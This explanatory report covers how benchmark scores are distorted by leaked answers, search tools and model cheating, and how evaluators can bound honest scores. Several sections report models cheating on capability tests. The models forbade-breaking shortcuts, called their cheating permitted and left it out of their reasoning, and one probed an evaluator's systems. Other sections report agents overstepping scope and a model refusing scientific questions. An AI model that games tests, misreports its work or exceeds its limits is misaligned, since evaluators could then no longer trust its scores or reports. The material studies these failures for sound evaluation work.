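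Counting copied answers as wrong is a sensible way to measure how many answers the model demonstrably worked out itself. But it underestimates what the model would have scored without leaks, because the model would have solved many of those questions anyway. The best way to estimate that score is to rerun the flagged questions with the leaking sites blocked, preferably with several attempts at each. The evaluator should also rerun some unflagged questions with the same sites blocked. If the score on those falls too, the block may be removing useful material, or the reviewers may have missed some leaks.

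Anthropic's correction also shows that one review isn't always enough. Anthropic found the 11 cases, and three more on HLE, only with the improved system. Accounting for the three HLE cases lowered Claude's score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

### Keeping questions private

HLE's developers tried to remove questions with answers online before they finalised the public set in April 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how they identified questions that models got right with search and wrong without it, then removed those whose answers people could easily find. This is a good use of paired runs, but it can't detect a copy that someone uploads later. Han and colleagues found the leaks on Hugging Face in May and June 2025.

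HLE also has a private set of questions, which its developers describe as equal in quality and difficulty to the public ones. If an agent gained 20 points from search on the public set and 15 on the private set, leaks could plausibly explain most of the 5-point difference. As of August 2025, Scale AI had not reported scores on the private set.

Test questions are harder to keep private when agents search the web. Han and colleagues warn that publishing an agent's search logs can spread the questions further, although outsiders need those logs to look for leaks. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest.

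Keeping the question private doesn't hide its source either. Wang and colleagues gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are based on PubMed articles. They found leaks on 65 of them according to their appendix, or 78 percent according to the main text. As with the chemists' forum post, whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can weigh conflicting studies for itself should write questions that no single article answers.

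### Fixed document collections

In a sandboxed run, the evaluator can check the documents for leaks in advance and give every model the same ones. Chen, Ma and colleagues built such a collection, *BrowseComp-Plus*, for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and filling gaps. The researchers also added pages that looked relevant but didn't contain the evidence, bringing the total to 100,195 documents.

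However, a sandbox also replaces the search engine, which can affect the score more than leaks do. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two retrievers, the programs that choose which documents a search returns. BM25 is an older method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model that compares meanings. They also report GPT-5's score with Google's search service.

| Search tool | GPT-5's score | Gap from no search, in points |
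|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | |
| Fixed collection with BM25 | 55.9% | 29.7 |
| Google | 59.9% | 33.7 |
| Fixed collection with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.1% | 43.9 |

Moving from Google to the collection would lower the score by four points with BM25 and raise it by ten points with the better retriever, a rise that contamination can't explain. Neither difference measures leaks, though an evaluator who used BM25 might conclude that the sandbox had removed four points of contamination.

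For weaker models, the retriever matters even more. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 15.5 percent with BM25 and 36.1 percent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6 percent when it had to find the supporting documents with BM25 and 93.5 percent when Chen and colleagues gave it all of them, so most of the difficulty of these questions seems to lie in finding the evidence. GPT-4.1's score also rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent when it could open whole documents instead of seeing only the beginning of each.

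Search tools on the live web differ too. In *BrowseComp*, OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models and search engines, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 82.2, 86.3 and 89.0 percent with three search engines under the same 25-turn limit. The company tested each engine on a different number of questions, between 567 and 820, so part of the difference may come from the questions. Still, the results suggest that a gap of a few points between two search agents is weak evidence that one found more leaked answers.

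The fixed collection excludes a third of the original questions, mostly because o3 or the students couldn't gather enough evidence for them, and the remaining questions may favour the kinds of pages that o3 finds easily. It also contains only text, and some useful documents may lack a label. An agent's score on it is therefore an imperfect guide to how well the agent would search the web.

A fixed collection lets an evaluator measure the effect of leaks separately. The evaluator can add pages containing the questions and answers to a copy of the collection, then run the same model with the same retriever on both versions. Because only the leaked pages differ, the change in score shows how much they help, apart from chance variation between runs. To apply the result to the live web, the evaluator would still need to know how often the model finds such pages there.

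## When a model breaks the rules about help

A fixed document collection limits what a model can look up, but many evaluators instead just instruct the model not to search for the solution. Like the honor code on Serrano's midterm, that instruction sets a limit without enforcing it. If the model searches anyway and gets the right answer, the evaluator knows that the model had forbidden help but not whether it would have succeeded without it.

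### How often models try to cheat

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five models it had checked for cheating in its cyber tests. The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which require hacking within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

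An AI monitor read the record of every run. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate has a margin of error of two to three points even if the runs were independent, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

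These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't measure how much cheating raised any model's score. An attempt can fail, and a model that cheats successfully might have solved the task anyway. The detected attempts could have added 12.6 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score only if every one had succeeded on a task the model would otherwise have failed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has entered its published scores, though it can't rule out cases its reviewers missed.

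Asking the model can't reliably replace this review. When AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the rules allowed what they had done, which may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

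In the most serious case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually tried to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. Evaluators should repair or remove such a task even if the model obeys the rules, because failing it is not evidence about the model's ability.

### What a 50 percent time horizon measures

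METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it expects the model to complete half the time. METR measures that length by how long a skilled person needs for the task, which is usually much longer than the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the rest. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

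odds of success = (h/t)^b

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50 percent. With a horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task and a 33 percent chance on a 16-hour task.

The 228 tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In March 2026, it warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

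Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

### Three results from the same runs

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method that the task forbade. AISI had found a slightly lower cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.4, which suggests that the ranking depends on the tasks, the instructions and the definition of cheating.

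METR calculated the horizon in three ways, each based on a different assumption about how the model would have done on the same tasks if it had attempted them honestly.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Assumption about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | They would all have failed |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | They would have succeeded as often as the remaining attempts at tasks of similar length |
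| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | They would all have succeeded |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The resulting 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

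An invented example shows how a modest change in the score can affect the horizon so much. A model makes 50 attempts at two-hour tasks and succeeds on 40. It also makes 50 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 10 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 20 fail honestly.

- Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 20 percent on the long tasks and a horizon of 5.7 hours.
- Leaving it out gives 10 successes in 30 attempts, or 33 percent, and a horizon of 8 hours.
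- Counting it as success gives 60 percent and a horizon of 38 hours.

The overall score rises only from 50 to 70 percent between the first treatment and the last, but the horizon grows almost sevenfold. Adding successes on long tasks flattens the curve, so it crosses 50 percent at a much longer task length. Here that length is more than twice that of the longest task, where there are no results to check the curve against.

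#### Why leaving runs out is not neutral

Leaving out the disputed runs removes more evidence about hard tasks than about easy ones, because a model that can finish a task in a few steps has little to gain from a shortcut. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) reports that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

If the model cheats in all six attempts at a task, excluding those attempts removes the task from the analysis. This happened to several of the long tasks that would have been most useful to METR for estimating the task length at which GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to half. Without them, many curves fitted the remaining results about equally well, which is why the interval became so wide.

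#### Why METR trusted none of the figures

Counting cheating as failure comes closest to giving a safe minimum, but only if the reviewers found all the cheating. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed all three results. METR considered none of them a robust measure of the model's abilities.

To judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, METR drew on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests largely on evidence from outside METR's own test, some of it from the model's developer.

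METR has since released a November update to the test, with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high estimates less uncertain, but evaluators will still have to decide how to count cheating.

### Warning the model

The easiest way to reduce cheating is to forbid it more clearly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 22 models with 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench. Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's own files. The third listed the forbidden actions and stated that the test was monitored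 and that cheating would result in automatic failure.

| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks passed | Passed without detected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary prohibition | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Stern warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Models in the first row that searched for published solutions had not broken any rule they had been given, so that row doesn't measure rule-breaking. The fall from 33.0 to 18.6 percent mostly shows the effect of stating a rule, and the further fall to 8.5 percent shows the effect of making the rule sterner and more specific. Kouremetis and colleagues added the threat and the list of forbidden actions at the same time, so it's unclear which mattered more.

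The second row excludes one model because it hardly attempted the tasks. Among the other 21, the stern warning cut attempted cheating from 18.6 to 6.8 percent, while the number of tasks passed without detected cheating barely changed, from 174 to 173. But Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks under the ordinary prohibition and only 14 under the stern warning, with no detected cheating in either case. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs can differ by about four tasks through chance alone. The drop of six is larger than that, so a warning may sometimes discourage legitimate work too.

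Warnings worked much better against some kinds of cheating than others. Models searched the web for solutions on 161 tasks with no rule, but on only 25 with the stern warning. They looked for answers inside the test environment on 15 tasks with no rule and 20 with the stern warning. Eight of the 22 models still passed at least one task with the help of cheating after the stern warning.

The overall rates are far above the 0.3 percent that CAISI's transcript review found on Cybench, partly because the definitions differ. Kouremetis and colleagues counted failed attempts as cheating, and also any search that named the challenge or the competition it came from, even if the model found nothing useful.

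### Warning students

The evidence on students is mixed. Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues compared an honor code with a stern warning in an online course with 409 students, in *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*. The warning significantly reduced cheating, but the honor code's smaller effect was not significant. *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomized experiment in which honesty statements made no significant difference to exam scores. Scores are only an indirect sign of cheating, so the experiment could have missed a small reduction in cheating.

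Gentler messages can also reduce cheating. In *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026) gave 1,232 people an unsupervised word puzzle with a reward for success. Some first read a short message that appealed to their independence, confidence, values or sense of what others do. The share who cheated on every item fell from 33 percent without a message to 19 percent with one, and the share who never cheated rose from 53 to 63 percent. The share who cheated on only some items also rose, from 14 to 18 percent, because the messages made some people cheat less but not stop.

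Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier tested three messages on 997 people and found that an honor code reminder worked better than a warning, the opposite of what Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues found. So it's hard to predict which message will work best in a new setting. Mukherjee and colleagues note that some earlier interventions reduced cheating by 20 to 70 percent. The stern warning's effect on the 21 models, a 63 percent reduction compared with the ordinary prohibition, is near the top of that range.

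None of these messages eliminated cheating in any group. Even if a warning works no better on models than on students, it is still worth giving because it leaves the evaluator with fewer disputed runs to resolve.

### What honest attempts would have scored

The warning experiment is also a rough check on the assumptions behind METR's three results. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, 11 of them by cheating. Counting those 11 as failures leaves 8 passes, or 35 percent. But when the instructions prohibited cheating, the model passed 20 tasks, with no cheating detected. Evidently it could do most of the tasks without cheating, but took shortcuts when the instructions didn't forbid them.

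Without the prohibition, GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks, but only two of them cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. With the prohibition, it passed nine cleanly, so it could probably have passed most of the original 10 cleanly too.

The right way to score attempts where a model cheats depends partly on when it cheats. A model might solve a certain task half the time and cheat only when it gets stuck. In six attempts, it would typically solve the task three times and cheat three times. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives the correct score of 50 percent, while excluding them gives 100 percent.

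Another model with the same ability might decide at random, before starting work, to cheat in three of its six attempts. It would solve half of the other three on average. Here, leaving out the attempts where it cheated gives the correct 50 percent, while counting them as failures gives 25 percent.

In the warning experiment, cheating began at almost any point in a run. With no rule against it, the median start was 42 percent of the way through. Neither simple assumption fits that pattern, so evaluators shouldn't expect one treatment to be right for every run. Even a late start doesn't prove the model was stuck, because it may have given up on a method that would have worked.

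### Reporting bounds

In an invented test, the rules allow a model to search for general information but not for the solutions. If the model searches for the solutions anyway, and the transcripts don't show how it would have scored without them, the evaluator should report the lowest and highest scores it could have earned by following the rules.

| Result of the run | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed honestly | 120 |
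| Passed with cheating | 20 |
| Failed after trying to cheat | 10 |
| Failed honestly | 50 |
| Total | 200 |

The ordinary score is 140 out of 200, or 70 percent. If the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, its honest score is 60 percent. If it would have passed them all, its honest score is 75 percent. The upper bound is higher than the ordinary score because the model might have passed the ten tasks where its cheating failed if it had worked honestly. With an unassisted score of 50 percent, the score gap is between 10 and 25 points.

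These bounds don't include sampling error. A cautious way to include it is to take the bottom of the 95 percent interval around the lower bound and the top of the one around the upper bound, which gives a range of 53 to 81 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same method gives a minimum of five hours and no usable maximum.

Missed cheating can make even the lower bound too high. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of the successful cheating and find 20 cases, there were probably about 25 in total, and about five are still counted among the 120 passes that look honest. The lower bound then falls to about 57.5 percent. Long transcripts are the hardest to review. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer overlooked violations in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and they added a program that searched for known patterns before people checked the disagreements.

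Whether these bounds are close enough depends on the decision. They would be close enough to determine whether a developer had to add safeguards if the threshold were a score of 55 percent, but not if it were 65 percent.

For some recent models, the bounds may be close enough together for most purposes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 test by the safety company Gray Swan, with 25 scenarios in which agents could game their scoring or overstep limits. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its scoring or overstepped limits 0.8 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. If those rates held in an ordinary capability test, the bounds would be less than a point apart for Astra and almost useless for Flash.

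Review would still be necessary even if a model's rate of breaking the rules were zero. In a test of whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible, OpenAI reported a rate of 48.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

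### When to rerun in a closed environment

An evaluator should rerun the test in a closed environment if the bounds lead to different decisions and the task can be done without open access. The evaluator would need to remove the forbidden material and the routes to it, both in the test environment and on the web.

Rerunning only the attempts in which the model cheated can give it an unfair second chance. The model that cheats when stuck solved its task honestly in three of six attempts. If the evaluator reruns only the other three, the model will solve about half of them. Its recorded success rate then rises to about 4.5 out of 6, or 75 percent, although its real rate is 50 percent.

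Rerunning every attempt at every task avoids this problem. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can rerun all six attempts at each task where the model cheated at least once, which removes much of the bias. When only a few answers are affected, as with the 11 that Anthropic reran on BrowseComp, the second chance barely changes the score.

Some tests, such as those meant to measure what an attacker with internet access could do, lose their purpose in a closed environment. For these tests, the evaluator can keep the open run, explicitly forbid cheating, review every transcript and report the bounds. A closed run on the tasks that don't need the internet would show whether honest attempts at those tasks tend to score near the upper or lower bound.

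## Whether a correction carries over to other models and benchmarks

An evaluator who can't run a model without tools, even on a sample of the questions, might use the gap between scores with and without tools for other models on the same benchmark, or for the same model on another benchmark.

### Twelve models on Japanese finance exams

Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) published enough paired scores in *JFinBench* to test this idea. They gave 12 models 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. The exams took place after all the reported training cutoffs, but only three of the 12 models have a reported cutoff.

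Without tools, each model answered in a single response of up to 131,072 tokens. With tools allowed, it had a terminal, web access and up to six hours per question. Sugiura and colleagues ran every model three times each way. They tried two general harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, plus the developer's own harness where their software supported it, and reported each model's best result.

Every model scored higher with tools, with gains ranging from 0.6 points for Claude Fable 5 to 29.9 points for GLM 5.3 Flash. Most of the unassisted failures came from missing knowledge. For example, Fable 5 got an accounting question wrong in all three unassisted runs because it relied on rules that a March 2026 amendment had changed. With tools, it looked up the current law and answered correctly all three times.

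Leaked answers probably explain little of the gains. The instructions prohibited answer keys, and another model checked a condensed transcript of every attempt. In the Terminus-2 runs, it found eight of 11,556 attempts in which a search result had shown the answer, and Sugiura and colleagues scored all eight as zero. The transcripts included only the beginning and end of long tool outputs, so the check may have missed other leaks.

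The difference in budgets may matter more. Five models, including GLM 5.3 Flash, sometimes reasoned until they hit the token limit and never gave an answer. Some of GLM's 29.9 points may therefore come from having more tokens to work with rather than from anything it looked up.

Models that scored higher without tools generally scored higher with them too. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that a model's own knowledge helps it decide what to look up and how to apply it. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With tools, a model usually still gets the questions right that it could answer without them, which would link the two scores even if knowledge didn't help with searching.

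### Testing the exam boards' formula

If the two scores are so closely related, one might predict the other. The predictions and errors below are new calculations from the published scores, not results that Sugiura and colleagues report.

The calculation uses the linear formula from statistical moderation, replacing the coursework mark with the tool-permitted score and the exam mark with the unassisted score. It leaves out one model at a time and predicts that model's unassisted score using the means and spreads of the other 11. This is a harder task than exam boards face, since they normally have an exam mark for every student in the group.

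The 11 models other than GLM 5.3 Flash average 87.4 with tools and 73.4 without, and their scores are 1.83 times as spread out without tools. GLM scored 87.6 with tools, so the formula predicts an unassisted score of 73.4 + 1.83 × (87.6 − 87.4), or 73.8. GLM scored 57.7 without tools, so the prediction is 16.1 points too high.

The last two columns show the errors from the formula and from subtracting the other models' average gap. A positive error means the prediction was too high.

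| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap | Error of the formula | Error of subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 0.6 | −8.2 | −16.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 3.7 | −3.3 | −12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 5.4 | −4.3 | −10.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.9 | 9.5 | −0.9 | −6.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 91.0 | 11.1 | −1.0 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 91.5 | 18.4 | +7.6 | +3.4 |
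| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 85.9 | 23.4 | +7.4 | +8.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1 | 86.3 | 24.2 | +8.7 | +9.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 15.6 | −15.2 | +0.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 75.1 | 16.9 | −12.9 | +1.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 29.9 | +16.1 | +15.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 75.8 | 24.9 | −1.4 | +10.5 |
| Average size of error | | | | 7.2 | 8.4 |

Both methods are more accurate than guessing that each model would match the average unassisted score of the others, which gives an average error of 14.9 points. But an error of 7 or 8 points is still large when only 12.4 points separate the best model from the best open-weight model.

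Subtraction is least accurate for the strongest models because it takes 16 or 17 points from scores that tools had barely raised. The formula handles this ceiling effect better because it widens the gaps between scores, but it widens them too much at the bottom and puts Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4 well below their real scores.

Other simple methods do about as well. Ordinary regression, which gave the best estimate when correcting one model's score from a sample of its own tasks, has an average error of 7.5 points here. Assuming that tools close the same share of the gap between each model's score and 100 gives an average error of 6.8 points.

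Another method estimates each model's unassisted score by using that of the other model whose score with tools is closest. Its average error is 3.6 points, much lower than the other methods', when each model uses its best harness. With Terminus-2 for every model, its error rises to 7.7 points, the formula's rises to 7.9, and subtraction's falls slightly to 8.2.

Two of the Terminus-2 results show why a method that uses only the score with tools can't reliably predict the score without them. Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 86.1 and 85.3 with tools, but 79.9 and 62.1 without. The method would have to predict nearly the same unassisted score for both models, so it would be wrong by about eight points or more for at least one of them.

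### Models need tools for different questions

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied one source of these differences. Earlier research had usually labelled each question as needing a tool or not for all models. Cheng and colleagues instead ran each model on each question ten times without tools. If the model failed at least once, they counted that model as needing a tool for the question.

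They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and recorded when each one used it. These percentages come from their counts:

| Model | Problems on which it needed the calculator | Used it when needed | Used it when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 31% |

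Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator on 2,085 problems, nearly four times as many as Qwen3-8B, but used it on only 526 of them. Qwen3-8B used it on 438 of the problems where it needed it. Llama also used the calculator more often on problems it could already solve reliably than on those it couldn't. A prediction of Llama's gain based on how often it needed help would probably be far too high.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, all four models needed a search tool for 26 to 31 percent of the questions, but which questions these were differed between models. A correction estimated on one model could therefore be right for another model's total score but wrong for particular topics.

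The standard for needing a tool is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing help. The models are also small and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be much better at deciding when to use a tool. But the gap will still depend on which questions a model can't answer alone and how it handles them.

A model's use of tools can change even if its knowledge stays the same. Cheng and colleagues found that a model's internal activity often indicated whether it needed a tool, even when it made the wrong choice about calling one. They used this signal to force or block tool calls, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary or missing calls on held-out arithmetic problems from 41.6 to 9.4 percent. If a developer made a similar change in an update, a gap between scores with and without tools measured before the update might no longer apply.

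### Borrowing from a close relative

A correction is more likely to carry over between closely related models. Moonshot produced Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Subtracting K3's gap from K3.1 Pro's tool-permitted score gives 81.8, which is 1.6 points below its actual unassisted score. The same calculation with MiMo-V2.6-Pro's gap predicts the unassisted score of the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash to within 0.7 points. When all four models are run with Terminus-2, the two errors are 2.5 and 0.9 points.

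These are only two pairs, picked after the scores were known, so they don't establish a rule. Using the gap from Kimi K2.6, an older relative of Kimi K3, works less well and underestimates Kimi K3's score by 4.5 points.

A correction can fail even between models in the same family, because the gap between scores with and without tools depends on the harness. Kimi K2.6 scored 59.1 without tools, 74.7 with mini-SWE-agent (a gain of 15.6 points) and 43.9 with Kimi Code, its developer's own harness (a loss of 15.2). Kimi K3 scored 91.0 with the same version of Kimi Code. Applying K2.6's correction would add 15.2 points, giving K3 an impossible score of 106.2 without tools.

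Claude Fable 5 also scored lower with its developer's harness, Claude Code (91.9), than with no tools (95.8). Every model scored higher with either of the two general harnesses than without tools.

### Published scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers often publish HLE scores both with and without tools. R&D World (2026) collected four such pairs from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials, and Vellum reproduced three more from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.1.

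| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

In OpenAI's launch comparison, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent on HLE with tools. Someone who had only that figure could estimate Astra's unassisted score by subtracting any of the seven gaps. GPT-5.5's gap would give 46.4 percent, and Fable 5.1's would give 53.1 percent. GPT-5.5 has the advantage of coming from the same developer, but it is older, and there is no good way to choose between the two estimates without running Astra unassisted.

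#### What the two runs allowed

The gaps also depend on conditions that a table of scores leaves out. According to a digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model's tool-permitted run let it search the web, open pages and run code, and use up to 3 million tokens per question by periodically condensing its earlier work. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript, and counted confirmed cases of retrieved answers as wrong.

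Changing any of these conditions could change the gap. A smaller budget would probably lower the score with tools, while fewer blocked sites might raise it. JFinBench used a time limit instead of Anthropic's token limit. It also told models not to consult answer keys, but didn't block the sites that held them.

The largest differences may come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. That 37-point difference is larger than any gap between JFinBench scores with and without tools. The number of agents also affects scores. In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on BrowseComp as a single agent and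 93.3 percent as a team.

#### Which model answered

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Fable's stricter safeguards make it refuse some scientific questions. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, Fable 5 refused 9 percent of HLE questions and scored 53 percent, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got 58 percent of the remaining questions right, close to the 57.8 percent that Anthropic reports without tools. Subtracting the 53 percent from the 63.8 percent that Anthropic reports with tools would give a gap of 10.8 points instead of 6.0, and much of the difference could come from refusals.

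Artificial Analysis also used a feature that passes questions flagged by Fable 5's safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8 percent of tasks across its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. A score that includes Opus 4.8's answers is useful to customers who will have the same feature, but it reflects the performance of both models. If the 53 percent score includes those answers, refusals explain less of the difference.

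### From one benchmark to another

Claude Fable 5 has published scores with and without tools on both benchmarks, and tools added ten times as many points on HLE as on JFinBench. The linear formula does not carry over from JFinBench to HLE. When fitted to all 12 models on JFinBench, it estimates an unassisted score of 26.9 percent from Fable 5's 63.8 percent with tools on HLE, which is 31 points below the real unassisted score. Subtracting JFinBench's average gap of 15.3 points gives 48.5 percent, which is closer but still 9 points too low.

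The formula does so badly because 63.8 is far below the 12 tool-permitted scores used to fit it, the lowest of which was 74.7. Nothing in the data shows that the same line continues that far down.

Adjusting for the ceiling, by measuring the gain from tools as a share of the distance to a perfect score, does not make a correction carry over reliably between benchmarks. Tools closed 58 percent of that distance for GPT-6 Astra on JFinBench. On HLE, Astra with tools was still 42.8 points short of a perfect score. If tools had closed 58 percent of the distance there too, those 42.8 points would be the remaining 42 percent. The full distance would then be 101 points, which would put Astra's score without tools below zero. For Fable 5, tools closed 14 percent of the distance on both benchmarks, but this match was a coincidence. It is also unreliable, because a gap of 0.6 points is small enough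 for chance variation to change the share considerably.

The difference between the gaps is unsurprising. Many JFinBench questions depend on a rule that a model can look up in the Japanese government's database of laws. HLE's developers removed questions whose answers people could easily find online, so a search tool helps less.

### How quickly a correction ages

A correction measured on one model can also be wrong for a newer model on the same benchmark. Between Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, the HLE score with tools fell slightly, from 64.7 to 64.5 percent. Subtracting April's 7.9-point gap between the scores with and without tools would put Mythos 5 at 56.6 percent without tools, which would suggest that the model had not improved. Its actual score without tools was 59.0 percent, 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview's.

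The same thing happened between Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. Applying Fable 5's gap to Fable 5.1 would put its unassisted score at 59.0 percent instead of 60.9, missing more than half of the 3.1-point improvement.

Chance could explain part of these changes. HLE has 2,500 questions, and if each model attempted them once, Wang's rule of thumb gives each gap a standard error of about one point. But even if the gap had stayed the same, no one could have known that without new unassisted runs.

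The September pair was soon out of date for the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out ten weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. An evaluator who keeps using a borrowed correction should therefore remeasure it with each release, and by then it is usually simpler to run the new model without tools on the whole test.

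### What a published pair has to state

Other people can judge whether a gap is close enough to their own case only if they know how the developer or evaluator measured it. Before anyone reuses a pair of scores, its publisher should state:

1. The exact model version, the date of each run and the safeguards in place. If another model answered some of the questions, the publisher should give the number.
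2. The benchmark version, the questions used in both runs and the weight of each part. JFinBench, for example, weights its six exams equally although one has 93 questions and another has 24.
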